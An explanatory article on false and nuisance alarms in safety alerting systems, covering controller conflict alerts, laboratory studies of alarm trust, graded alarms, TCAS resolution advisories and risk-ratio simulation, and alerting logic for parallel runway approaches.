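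Other details suggest that controllers were right not to respond to most of the alerts, even though these figures look like a strong cry wolf effect. In a larger sample of 1,573 conflict alerts, none led to an operational error, the official category for a controller's failure to keep aircraft apart. About half of the aircraft in the en-route alerts had a special status, as with military planes whose maneuvers the controllers had arranged in advance. 31% of en-route alerts disappeared within one radar update, or 12 seconds, before any response could have taken effect.

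When controllers did respond, 67% of the aircraft received the first message before the alert. Allendoerfer and colleagues therefore estimate that up to 87% of en-route conflict alerts gave controllers no useful information, which is roughly the 62% without a response plus two-thirds of the remaining 38%. This is much higher than the 47% in the radar study because it includes correct alerts about conflicts that a controller was already handling. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), a later paper from the same team, counts only the 62% as unnecessary.

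The timing of responses after an alert is harder to interpret. When a controller's first action came after the alert, the median delay was 88 seconds for an instruction to change course, height or speed, and 78 seconds for an advisory about other traffic. Delays this long could mean that controllers distrusted the alerts, or that they trusted them but wanted to see how the situation developed. Three instructions that were clearly about the conflict came a median of only 4 seconds after the alert.

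Neither study can rule out rare failures of the kind that prompted the FAA's request. Even with no operational errors after 1,573 alerts, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 500. Allendoerfer and colleagues think desensitization may have contributed to the earlier incidents, but they infer this from research in other fields. They also describe an accident investigation that found someone at an FAA facility had muffled the speaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape. This makes every later warning quieter, including the true ones, and a study of how controllers respond to working alerts would not detect it.

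### Unreliable alarms in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can vary the share of true alarms while keeping everything else the same. In a 1995 study by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, as summarized by Manzey and colleagues, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true, and most participants answered roughly that share of them. This behavior, known as probability matching, is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, answering all of them is right 75% of the time, while answering a random 75% of them is right only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time.

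When dangers are rare, operators who matched their response rate to the share of alerts that are true would miss almost every danger. In the first section's example, one alert in 150 was true and the system detected 77 of 100 dangers. Operators who answered one alert in 150 at random would respond, on average, to about one danger in 200. The system would be almost worthless, even though its detector and threshold had not changed.

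Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range of reliability with 56 students, who ran a simulated chemical plant. While the students did arithmetic as a second task, an alarm flagged containers that might be faulty. The alarm had a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40%. Only the base rate of faults varied, so the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%. When 70% or 90% of the alarms were true, the students answered nearly every alarm. When 10% were true, they answered about 16% of alarms by the second half of the experiment. Of the 35 students for whom half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered practically all.

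The students who ignored the alarms may have been using the best strategy. They gained two points for each correct decision and lost two for each miss or false alarm, so the break-even probability was 50%. When fewer than half of the alarms are true, and nothing else distinguishes the true ones, ignoring them all earns the most points. An air traffic controller should have a far lower break-even probability, because a miss is much worse than a needless instruction. The experiment shows that some people ignore alarms when doing so earns the most points, but many do not.

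The result changed in a second experiment, in which 80 students could check the alarms. Checking a container took about eight seconds and always showed whether the alarm was true, but students could not do the arithmetic while they checked. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, students checked almost all of them, and nobody ignored nine in ten. They made the correct decision after 98% of alarms, compared with 82% when 70% of alarms were true, because students with more reliable alarms often acted without checking. Checking took time, so students in groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true completed about 61 orders in the arithmetic task, compared with 75 in the experiment without checks.

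A third experiment almost doubled the time a check took, to about 14 seconds, but still only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of the alarms. In a fourth, the benefit of checking depended on how much other work the students had.

### More false alerts, better performance

Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), used a task closer to aviation. Student pilots kept a cursor inside a target with a joystick, as a stand-in for flying, while a display in the corner of the screen showed other aircraft. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and the pilots had to click on any that would pass within three miles. An alert helped them but was wrong for about a quarter of the aircraft.

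Twelve pilots used an alert with a neutral threshold, which gave 10 misses and 10 false alarms for every 80 aircraft. Another 12 used an alert with a lower threshold, which gave 4 misses and 16 false alarms. Lowering the threshold reduced the share of alerts that were true from 78% to about 70%. In some conditions, the pilots with the lower threshold took about a second longer to respond, which fits a mild cry wolf effect. But they detected conflicts much better (d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89), and their average error in the joystick task was 11% smaller. Wickens and Colcombe think these pilots could concentrate on flying because they trusted the alert not to miss much, which is reliance in Meyer's sense.

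Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the large gain in detection. The alert's d′ was only slightly higher in the second experiment, and different people used the two thresholds, so some of the gain may have come from differences between the people. Colcombe's dissertation reports the opposite result for the second task, which people did worse when the aid gave more false alarms. The frequent alerts may interrupt people as much as having fewer misses reassures them. Wickens and Colcombe also warn against extending their result to very low thresholds, because about half of the aircraft in their study were on a conflicting path and most of the alerts were true.

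Wickens and Dixon reviewed earlier experiments to estimate how reliable an aid must be for people to do better with it than without it. Wickens and Colcombe give this limit as about 75% reliability, and Allendoerfer and colleagues give it as 70%. People may continue to depend on an aid below the limit even though it makes their decisions worse. Allendoerfer and colleagues found that over 80% of controllers' alerts were unnecessary. They compare this with the limit and conclude that the alerts need dramatic improvement.

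That comparison mixes two measures. In Wickens and Colcombe's experiment, "75% reliable" means the system was right about 75% of all aircraft, including those for which it correctly gave no alert. By this measure, the detector in the first section's worked case is almost 99% reliable, yet only one in 150 of its alerts is true. The limit comes from experiments in which danger was common, and it does not set a minimum share of true alerts for rare dangers.

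### A threshold for the detector and the person together

The consequences of an alert depend on what the person does with it, so the best threshold for a detector working alone may be wrong for a detector working with a person. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analyzed this problem for factories, cockpits and power plants, where an automatic monitor alerts a human operator. According to Wickens and Colcombe's summary, the pair may detect more than the person alone only if the detector's false alarm rate is fairly low.

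One reason is that people have limited time. In the worked case, the best threshold for the detector alone was 2.27, which gave about 11,800 alerts per million situations, 77 of them true. Suppose the operator has time to deal with only 2,000. If the operator picks them at random, about 13 of the 77 true alerts will get a response. Raising the threshold to 2.9 reduces the number of alerts to about 1,900. The detector now catches only 54 dangers, but the operator responds to all of them, about four times as many as before.

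Having an operator check alerts can also justify a lower threshold. If the operator can quickly check an alert before acting, a false alarm takes a few seconds of attention instead of causing a needless maneuver. Under the cost formula, the threshold should be lower when false alarms do less harm, provided the operator has time for the extra checks. The designer therefore has to know how long a check takes and how many the operator can make in an hour, which the detector's ROC curve doesn't show.

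A person who sees the raw evidence also has a threshold. An alert makes danger more likely, so the person should need less evidence from the display to act after an alert and more when there is none. According to earlier research summarized in *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), people shift their threshold in the right direction but not far enough. They can then waste much of the information in a good alert. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) describes how operators often depend too little on alarm systems, so that the operator and system together distinguish danger from safety less well than the system would alone.

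### Graded alarms

An ordinary alarm sounds the same whether the evidence barely crosses the threshold or leaves almost no doubt. In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed "likelihood alarms", which show whether danger is merely possible or probable. Operators can then respond fastest when the evidence is strongest. The staged car alerts discussed earlier become more conspicuous as a crash gets closer, whereas a likelihood alarm shows how strong the evidence is, whether the danger is immediate or distant.

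In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared three versions of an alarm in the chemical-plant simulation. The 44 students could not check whether an alert was true. All three had a d′ of 1.7 and gave 68 alerts per 100 containers, but two divided the alerts into levels.

| Version | Alert | Number of alerts | Share true | Alerts answered |
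|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Red alarm | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two levels | Red alarm | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Two levels | Yellow warning | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three levels | Red alarm | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Three levels | Amber warning | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| Three levels | Yellow warning | 34 | 18% | 1 |

With graded alerts, the students answered every red alarm and ignored most of the yellow warnings, which were the alerts least likely to be true. They made fewer unnecessary repairs than the students with a single alert level, but they did not miss significantly fewer faulty containers. Students with three levels also made fewer wrong decisions overall than those with two.

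Wiczorek and colleagues offer a less favorable explanation for the three-level version's results. Its users treated yellow warnings almost like the green light that meant no fault, so they may have turned a graded alarm back into an ordinary one with a stricter threshold. A designer could get the same effect by raising the threshold of an ordinary alarm. Ignoring 33 of 34 yellow warnings could also be a serious mistake if the danger were rare and a miss very harmful, even with only 18% of the warnings true.

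Other results are mixed. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz found that likelihood alarms helped people with the monitored task when their other task was hard. Wickens and Colcombe gave pilots a middle level of alert for aircraft that would pass close to the three-mile limit, and found no general benefit. In their first experiment, pilots did slightly worse on the joystick task with graded alerts.

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, found that the value of graded alerts may depend on the detector's accuracy. Participants searched X-ray images of bags for weapons with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The ordinary version labeled each bag "Danger" or "Safe", and the graded version added "Warning" and "Possible safe". At 70% and 80% reliability, the two versions did not differ significantly. At 90%, people performed better with the ordinary version,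 and with the graded one their d′ was 1.87, well below the aid's own 2.56. The less certain labels may have encouraged people to overrule an aid that was better than they were. But only six people worked at each reliability level, and 30% of the bags contained a weapon, far more than at any real checkpoint.

### Why controllers kept responding

The field and laboratory results are more consistent than they first seem. Controllers have the radar display in front of them, much like the students in the experiments that let them check alarms. A glance may show that an alert is false, and an unnecessary glance is far less serious than a missed conflict between aircraft. FAA rules also require controllers to evaluate the reason for an alert without delay, while students who ignored alarms risked losing only a few points.

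Many of the false alerts also make sense to a controller. Allendoerfer and colleagues give the example of two aircraft flying towards the same point from opposite directions, one of which will turn away in 12 seconds. The program has no information about the turn, so it predicts a loss of separation. The alert is false, but the controller can see what caused it. In the driving experiment by Lees and Lee, false alerts whose cause drivers could understand increased compliance, while random ones reduced it.

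Finally, controllers have much less reason to ignore alerts when 53% are true than students do when only 10% are, so the field result may not apply where the share of true alerts is far lower. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of 315 conflict alerts recorded over 11 months in West African upper airspace, warns that controllers might start to disregard a system's alerts if false conflict alerts are frequent and sound the same as its other alarms.

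Even the field evidence from the US centers reveals little about how controllers treat an alert that surprises them. An alert is most valuable when the controller has overlooked a conflict, but in most of the recorded cases with a response, the controller had spoken to the pilot before the alert. Those cases show that controllers are good at finding conflicts. Surprises are also more likely when controllers are busy, and Manzey and colleagues' fourth experiment suggests that the protection checking offers depends on workload. The same limits on time and attention matter in the study of alarm fatigue on hospital wards.

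Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend several changes that would reduce interruptions. One is a snooze function that would let a controller silence an alert until the predicted loss of separation was closer, for example 45 seconds away instead of 75. Another is to grade alerts by urgency. They also propose research on including the aircraft's planned maneuvers in the prediction. In the example of the two approaching aircraft, a shorter look-ahead time would remove the false alert but make some true alerts come too late. Including the planned turn in the prediction could avoid the false alert without delaying any others.

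## What counts as a false alarm once the pilot has manoeuvred

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns pilots directly, whereas controllers have to pass a warning on by radio. Regulators require TCAS on large airliners worldwide. Its strongest alerts, called resolution advisories, are instructions to climb, descend, level off or limit vertical speed.

Instructions to manoeuvre are hard to classify using the four outcomes of signal detection theory. A scanner's alert doesn't change whether a bag contains a bomb, so someone can open the bag and record a hit or a false alarm. But once a pilot has climbed away from another aircraft, nobody can check whether the two would have collided. Winder and Kuchar (2000), in *Generalized Philosophy of Alerting with Applications for Parallel Approach Collision Prevention*, point out that the alert removes the opportunity to observe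 what would have happened without it.

The pilot's manoeuvre affects only the half of the table that covers alerts. If TCAS stays silent, the aircraft either collide, which is a miss, or pass safely, which is a correct silence. If it alerts and the pilot manoeuvres, a safe pass could be either a hit or a false alarm. The log therefore can't be used to calculate the share of alerts that were true, which is normally the easiest figure to get from a log.

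### How TCAS decides to alert

About once a second, TCAS sends a radio signal to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply. The delay gives the distance, and most replies include the altitude. TCAS then extends both aircraft's paths in a straight line and estimates the time to their closest approach and how far apart they will be at that point. It alerts the pilot if both numbers are small enough.

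TCAS alerts pilots in two stages, at times that depend on altitude (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007, *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*). Between 20 and 48 seconds before a predicted collision, a voice says "traffic, traffic" so that the pilots can look for the other aircraft. Then, 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision, TCAS issues a resolution advisory. To choose the advisory, it projects the result of a climb and of a descent, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds and reaches a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. It selects the direction that gives more separation, and then the mildest instruction that gives enough. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

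Like the controllers' conflict alerts, this projection leaves out planned manoeuvres, so an aircraft about to level off 1,000 ft below another looks the same as one that will keep climbing.

### Where the advisories occur

TCAS reports the resolution advisories it issues to radar stations on the ground. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) gives results from more than four years of these US reports. Of the advisories, 51% came when aircraft were flying in good visibility with an intended vertical separation of 500 ft, 15% in the traffic patterns around airports, 12% on approaches to parallel runways, and 6% when controllers were keeping aircraft 1,000 ft apart. Together, these normal procedures account for 84% of the advisories.

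The large share of advisories at 500 ft separation arises because US cruising altitude rules conflict with the TCAS alert threshold. US aircraft flying under instrument rules cruise at whole thousands of feet, and those under visual rules cruise 500 ft above a whole thousand. The vertical threshold in TCAS is at least 600 ft, so two aircraft passing at the correct heights can trigger an advisory if they also come close horizontally. Olszta and Olson (2011), in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*, examined 36,689 advisories around five US metropolitan areas. They attributed 66% to 500 ft separation, including cases in airport traffic patterns where jets fly 500 ft above propeller aircraft. Another 7% occurred when aircraft leveled off 1,000 ft apart.

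Jet transport aircraft currently have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, according to Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. Kuchar and Drumm counted one resolution advisory per 116 flight hours around Boston in 2005 and 2006. If that rate applied everywhere, there would be about 5.6 million advisories for every collision. The Boston rate is about ten times the rate in European airspace near airports, so the worldwide ratio is probably lower.

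The share of advisories that are needed is higher than one in 5.6 million, because the record leaves out the collisions that TCAS prevented. Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews obey. Without TCAS, there might then be a collision every 10 to 80 million flight hours, and between one in 90,000 and one in 700,000 advisories would prevent one. We could take the base rate as given in the earlier examples, but here it has to come from a simulation.

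### Unnecessary, unsuccessful, improper

Winder and Kuchar (2004), in *Hazard Avoidance Alerting with Markov Decision Processes*, replace the single idea of a false alarm with several definitions:

- An **unnecessary** alert is one without which no accident would have happened.
- An **unsuccessful** alert is one that an accident follows, because the alert came too late or because the response to it caused the accident.
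- An **improper** alert is one that the operator considers wrong. It includes nuisance alerts and alerts that seem to come too late.
- An **induced** accident is one that would not have happened without the alert.

These categories overlap. "Unnecessary" compares the alert with what would have happened without it, "unsuccessful" describes what did happen, and "improper" describes an opinion. A successful alert can therefore be unnecessary, and an induced accident follows an alert that is both unnecessary and unsuccessful. (The glossary of the same work calls an alert unnecessary only if no accident follows, which would leave out induced accidents. The wider definition is more useful, since an alert that causes an accident is the worst kind of unnecessary alert.)

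We can work out how often each combination occurs from one of Winder and Kuchar's examples. Two aircraft fly towards each other at the same height, closing at 743 ft per second, while their relative height drifts at random. Passing within 100 ft vertically counts as a collision. When they are 11,000 ft apart, or 14.8 seconds from passing, an alert tells one crew to climb. The drift over the remaining time has a standard deviation of about 68 ft, so without the alert the aircraft would collide in 86% of cases and miss by luck in 14%.

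If the crew takes five seconds to respond and then climbs steadily at 1,500 feet per minute, its aircraft gains 245 ft before the two pass. They then collide only if the other aircraft drifts up by 145 to 345 ft. Had the crew stayed level, an aircraft drifting up that far would have passed safely overhead. If the crew takes ten seconds to respond, its aircraft gains only 120 ft, and an upward drift of 20 to 220 ft causes a collision. The table assumes that the drift would have been the same with or without the alert.

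| Without the alert | With the alert | The alert is | Response after 5 s | Response after 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Safe pass | Successful and necessary | 86% | 55% |
| Safe pass | Safe pass | Successful but unnecessary | 12% | 7% |
| Collision | Collision | Unsuccessful but necessary | 0% | 31% |
| Safe pass | Collision | Unsuccessful and unnecessary (induced accident) | 2% | 7% |

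A radar recording shows whether the aircraft collided, but not whether a case belongs in the first row or the second, or in the third or the fourth. Winder and Kuchar therefore give both kinds of successful alert the same value when they design their alerting logic, although they admit that a necessary alert intuitively seems better.

An improper alert can fall in any row. If the crew had seen the other aircraft and were about to descend below it, they would probably consider the order to climb a nuisance. They might be right, or they might have misjudged the other aircraft's height and been heading for a collision.

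Real accidents are harder to classify. In July 2002 a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo aircraft, both with TCAS, collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. Kuchar and Drumm recount that 43 seconds before the collision, a controller told the Russian crew to descend. TCAS then issued an instruction to climb to the Russian crew and an instruction to descend to the DHL crew. The Russian crew followed the controller and the DHL crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

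The alert to the DHL crew was unsuccessful, and it may also have induced the accident. Without TCAS, the Russian crew would probably still have obeyed the controller, and the DHL aircraft would have stayed at 36,000 ft, about 1,000 ft above the point where they collided. But the alert to the DHL crew would probably have worked if the Russian crew had followed their own alert.

### Simulating the encounter twice

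A simulation can supply the missing half of the comparison. Engineers run an encounter once with the avoidance system and once without it, and repeat this for a large number of encounters. They usually count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically, because this does not require modeling the shape of each aircraft. Katz and colleagues put the chance that a near mid-air collision is an actual collision below 10%. The main result is the risk ratio:

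risk ratio = probability of a near mid-air collision with the system / probability without it

A ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference, and a ratio above 1 means it causes more near mid-air collisions than it prevents. Calculated in the same way from the collisions in the table, the ratio is about 0.02 if the crew responds after five seconds and 0.44 if it responds after ten.

Because the simulation produces both outcomes, engineers can also count unnecessary alerts and induced accidents directly. They can test a proposed change on the same encounters, which no flight test could do. Katz and colleagues note that the risk ratio is internationally accepted as a measure of safety. Engineers have used it to compare TCAS with its successor, ACAS X.

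The encounters come from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft fly when they are near each other. To build one, researchers extract close encounters from radar recordings and estimate how speed, height, turns and climbs depend on each other. The model then generates new encounters with the same statistical patterns. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) report that the data behind these models grew from 1,683 encounters to 427,367.

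The model depends on assumptions however much data is available. If a controller is directing both aircraft, the controller's instructions link their movements, so the model has to generate the two paths together. For aircraft flying visually without a controller, modelers generate each path separately. The wrong kind of model could produce too many or too few dangerous encounters, and the risk ratio would then be wrong even if the avoidance system were simulated perfectly. For new types of aircraft, there may be too little data, so modelers have to rely on expert judgment.

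Rare events are also hard to measure in simulation. If one encounter in a billion ends in a near mid-air collision, engineers need billions of runs for a reliable estimate. To save computing time, they can generate dangerous encounters more often than they really occur and give each one less weight in the result. The estimate can still be wrong if they have modelled those encounters badly.

Replaying real encounters avoids some of these assumptions. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos describe a collection of over 100,000 encounters that triggered TCAS alerts, which engineers replay with new alerting rules. However, if a pilot climbed in response to the original alert, the recording includes that climb, so engineers still have to reconstruct the flight without TCAS.

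Assumptions about the pilot can matter as much as those about the aircraft. In the Boston data, Kuchar and Drumm found that only 13% of responses to climb advisories were as prompt and strong as TCAS assumes. In 63%, the pilot responded in the right direction but more slowly or weakly than assumed, and in 24% the aircraft moved in the opposite direction. In the worked example, five more seconds of delay raised the risk ratio more than twentyfold. The factor of 62 for two aircraft with TCAS (a risk ratio of 0.016) applies only when both crews respond to their advisories.

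The risk ratio also doesn't show how many near mid-air collisions a system causes or how often it alerts, and a designer needs to know both. Suppose that 100 near mid-air collisions would occur without a system and 10 occur with it. The system might have prevented 90 and caused none, or prevented 96 and caused six. Both give a ratio of 0.1, but pilots and regulators might find the one that caused six much harder to accept. A system could also achieve a low ratio by alerting in almost every encounter.

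### Judging the alert by what was known

Another approach is to count an alert as reasonable if, given the evidence at the time, the probability of danger exceeded the break-even probability. In the worked example, that probability of danger was 86%. If alerting was right at 86%, it was right in every case, including the 14% in which the aircraft would have missed each other by luck.

The 2000 report by Winder and Kuchar applies a similar test to operators' opinions. They call an alert "perceived incorrect" if the operator believes, then or later, that the available information should have led to a better decision. A pilot may accept an unnecessary alert as reasonable, or mistake a necessary one for a false alarm. In their view, operators lose confidence in a system as they experience more alerts they perceive as incorrect, so the number of unnecessary alerts could predict trust poorly.

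This approach works for a single real alert, and it does not penalise a system for dangers that happened to pass. But it still requires a probability of danger, which must come from a model of how the aircraft might move. That probability is also hard to check against experience. Pilots who disregard an advisory give some evidence of what happens without a manoeuvre, but they are not a random sample. Kuchar and Drumm believe that some of those who moved the opposite way could see the other aircraft, and their encounters were probably safer than average.

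Whether an alert counts as false also depends on whose information we use to judge it. When an aircraft is climbing fast towards its assigned height, TCAS may predict a collision with an aircraft 1,000 ft above that height. The alert is reasonable given the measured speed and height, but the pilots know they are about to level off. Pilots can avoid some of these alerts by climbing or descending more slowly just before they level off, and Winder and Kuchar mention that aviation procedures encourage this.

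### Is an alert at a legal distance false?

Olszta and Olson argue that many of the advisories issued when aircraft are 500 ft apart vertically are correct. The designers of TCAS chose a threshold that would trigger an advisory for two level aircraft at that separation, because a sudden climb or descent would leave little time to react. An aircraft covers 500 ft in 20 seconds at 1,500 feet per minute, and in 12 seconds at 2,500 feet per minute. The designers assumed that the pilot would need five of those seconds to begin responding.

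These advisories also tend to be mild. In 90% of encounters between level aircraft 500 ft apart, TCAS issued only preventive advisories, which tell pilots not to change their vertical speed. A preventive advisory partly solves the problem of the missing comparison, because an aircraft that stays on its path shows roughly what it would have done without the alert. This doesn't hold if the pilot was about to descend and stayed level because of the advisory. The recording would look the same as if the pilot had never planned to descend, although the alert may have prevented a collision.

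The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, calls an advisory unnecessary if the system issued it "in accordance with its technical specifications" but there was no risk of collision (quoted by Olszta and Olson). Winder and Kuchar call an alert unnecessary if no accident would have happened without the alert. If two aircraft had a 50% chance of colliding but would have missed, the alert was unnecessary by Winder and Kuchar's definition but not by the agency's, because there was a risk.

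The defense of these advisories convincingly explains what the designers intended, but it does not settle whether they chose the right threshold. An alert can follow its specification and still be bad if the specification includes too many safe encounters. Olszta and Olson conclude that the extra workload is probably small, but they infer this from the types of advisory, because radar data can't show how distracted the pilots were or what they thought of the system.

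Designers and pilots can therefore mean different things by a nuisance alert. A designer sorting radar records may count every advisory issued at a standard separation as a nuisance, even one that the pilots found useful. A pilot judges whether an alert is a nuisance by what it interrupts and what the crew already knows. Kuchar and Drumm give the example of a crew landing on one of two parallel runways while watching the neighboring aircraft through the window. An advisory then distracts them when they most need to concentrate on the approach, even if it requires no change.

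The nuisance rate depends heavily on how a nuisance is defined. In Olszta and Olson's data, 73% of advisories came at standard separations of 500 or 1,000 ft, but only 15% of those required a climb or descent. Counting every advisory at a standard separation as a nuisance gives a rate of 73%, while counting only the ones that also required a climb or descent gives about 11%.

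## Choosing the moment to alert on parallel landings

When two aircraft land side by side, an alert that comes too early makes a crew abandon a safe landing, and one that comes too late leaves no room to escape. Airports had good reason to study this timing in the 1990s. In clear weather, US rules let aircraft land independently on parallel runways as little as 700 ft apart, because the pilots can see each other. When pilots had to rely on instruments, the minimum was 4,300 ft, and airports with closer runways had to stagger their traffic. *A Probability-Based Alerting Logic for Aircraft on Parallel Approach* (Carpenter and Kuchar, 1997) cites a Boeing estimate that independent landings could raise an airport's operations per hour by 27%.

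During a parallel approach, an aircraft can leave its approach path and swerve across its neighbor's, which engineers call a blunder. One estimate from the time was one blunder in 25 million parallel approaches. An alerting system has to detect the blunder and get the threatened aircraft out of the way within seconds.

### The system operating characteristic curve

Kuchar developed the system operating characteristic curve for hazards of this type in *A unified methodology for the evaluation of hazard alerting systems* (1995) and a 1996 journal paper. Each point on the curve represents one moment in an encounter. Its height is the probability that an alert at that moment would succeed, and its horizontal position is the probability that the alert would be unnecessary because no accident would have happened without it.

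To calculate a point, a computer starts from the current measurements and repeatedly simulates the next minute or so, with and without the alert. The simulation includes sensor errors, the ways the other aircraft might move, the pilot's delay and the escape manoeuvre. An ROC curve does not include the last three. It also gives the probability of an alert in dangerous and in harmless situations, whereas both of Kuchar's probabilities start from the evidence available at the moment of the alert. The simulation therefore accounts for the base rate. If blunders are rare in the model, a small deviation will probably turn out to be harmless.

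The previous section's example of two aircraft flying towards each other at the same height shows how the point moves. The table follows the two aircraft over time, assuming at each moment that they are still at the same height. As before, an alert tells one crew to climb, and the crew takes either five or ten seconds to respond.

| Seconds before passing | Alert would be unnecessary | Alert would succeed (5 s response) | Alert would succeed (10 s response) |
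|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 21% | 99.97% | 97% |
| 14.8 | 14% | 98% | 62% |
| 12 | 10% | 89% | 21% |
| 10 | 7% | 67% | 7% |
| 8 | 5% | 31% | 5% |
| 5 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Two minutes out, the point is towards the upper right of the graph, since an alert would certainly work but would probably be unnecessary. As the aircraft approach, a collision becomes more likely and the point moves left. Then there is too little time left for the climb to work, and the point drops, ending at (0, 0), where the aircraft will collide with or without an alert. The ideal place to alert is the upper left corner, where an alert is certain to be both necessary and effective, but the point never gets there in this encounter.

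The diagonal of the graph is where an alert makes no difference. Both probabilities include the cases in which the aircraft would pass safely with or without the alert, so subtracting one from the other cancels these cases:

P(successful) − P(unnecessary) = P(collision prevented) − P(collision induced)

Above the diagonal, the alert prevents more collisions than it causes, and below the diagonal the reverse is true. In the example, suppose the other aircraft is 250 ft higher when the two are 14.8 seconds from passing. Without an alert, they would miss each other in about 99% of cases. If the crew is ordered to climb and responds after five seconds, its aircraft rises to almost exactly the other's height, and the two miss in only 14% of cases. This point is far below the diagonal, so the system should either give no alert or order a different manoeuvre.

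### Three rules for when to alert

In *Generalized Philosophy of Alerting*, Winder and Kuchar compare three systems for parallel landings, each of which uses a different reason to alert.

The Precision Runway Monitor, which allowed parallel landings on runways as close as 3,400 ft apart, alerts air traffic controllers when an aircraft leaves its approach path. The controllers watch a display that shows a 2,000 ft wide forbidden zone between the two paths. A caution sounds when the system predicts that an aircraft will enter the zone within ten seconds, and a warning sounds when the aircraft enters it. The controller then radios the threatened crew to turn away. This rule favors alerts that people will accept as justified, because an aircraft in the zone has plainly left its path.

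However, the rule uses only the aircraft's sideways position. It can trigger an alert about an aircraft too far ahead to hit anyone, and it gives no extra time when an aircraft turns sharply towards its neighbor. In tests with the most severe blunders, controllers took more than five seconds to respond in over a fifth of cases, and a busy radio channel could add more than eight seconds at worst. The wide zone compensates for these delays. If the runways were closer together, a zone of the same width would trigger alerts for aircraft that were wandering normally, and a narrower one would leave too little time.

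NASA's Airborne Information for Lateral Spacing (AILS) warns pilots directly, without going through a controller. Aircraft broadcast their position, speed and turn rate, and a computer in each cockpit projects a range of paths for the neighboring aircraft, from flying straight to continuing its current turn. For runways 2,500 ft apart, NASA set AILS to order the crew to break off the landing if any of these paths came within 550 ft of their aircraft, both horizontally and vertically, in the next 13 seconds. AILS also alerts crews that stray from their own path.

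AILS tries to avoid unnecessary alerts by requiring a specific predicted collision, but it does not check whether the escape would work. The time needed to escape varies between encounters, so a fixed 13 seconds will be too long for some and too short for others. AILS also assumes that blundering aircraft make simple turns, and its designers tested it on blunders of that type. Winder and Kuchar think that minimizing unnecessary alerts during blunders may also be the wrong goal. Blunders are so rare that pilots would hardly notice these alerts, while frequent alerts during normal landings would do far more damage to trust.

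The MIT logic, which Carpenter and Kuchar designed, simulates the escape manoeuvre and alerts when the probability of a collision during it reaches 0.001. Until then the system can wait, because a later alert will still be safe enough. On Kuchar's graph, the MIT logic alerts when the point falls to a height of 99.9%, wherever it is horizontally. AILS works more like a limit on the horizontal position, because it alerts once a collision seems likely enough, regardless of the point's height.

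A designer who fixes the safety of the escape cannot directly control unnecessary alerts. The rule can even trigger an alert when landing normally is safer than escaping, as in the example of climbing towards a higher aircraft. The 0.001 figure also depends on the accuracy of the model of how aircraft blunder, and Winder and Kuchar point out that too few blunders have been recorded to put error bounds on it. They suggest combining the rules, using departure from the path to identify the blundering aircraft and simulated escapes to decide which of its neighbors should break off.

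### Testing the MIT logic

The safety target came from the Precision Runway Monitor, whose program office estimated that one in 250 of the worst blunders, 30° turns towards the other runway, would still end in a collision. Carpenter and Kuchar set a stricter threshold of one in 1,000.

Simulating escapes during a flight would have taken too long, so the researchers simulated them in advance for 142,128 combinations of the intruding aircraft's position, speed, heading and bank angle. The simulation added random measurement errors, with standard deviations of 35 ft in position, 2.5° in heading and 5° in bank. The intruder continued its turn, while the threatened aircraft waited two seconds and then began a climbing turn away. Any pass within 500 ft counted as a collision.

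They used the results to make a table of distances at which to alert if the intruder was on a collision course. The distance was 800 ft for an intruder flying parallel at 120 knots, and 2,728 ft for one heading 30° towards the other runway and banking 30° in the same direction. The alert zone therefore grows when the intruder turns towards its neighbor, unlike the fixed zone of the Precision Runway Monitor.

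To test the logic, Carpenter and Kuchar used 39 approaches that pilots had flown in a simulator, six normal and 33 with a blunder. They varied the runway spacing and how far one aircraft was ahead of the other, which gave 42,822 simulated landings with both aircraft at the same height. The logic gave necessary and successful alerts in 3.4% of these landings and unnecessary ones in 3.3%, so about half of its alerts were unnecessary. In over 80% of the unnecessary alerts, the aircraft would have passed within 1,000 ft of each other, and many pilots would probably want an alert then.

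None of the unnecessary alerts came during a normal approach, but normal approaches made up only about 6,600 of the simulated landings, all based on six recorded flights. Even if they had been 6,600 independent flights, the true false alarm rate in normal approaches could be as high as one in 2,200. With one blunder in 25 million approaches, that rate would produce over 11,000 false alarms for every blunder. The test shows that the logic can distinguish a blunder from ordinary wandering, but it is far too small to show what share of alerts would be true in service.

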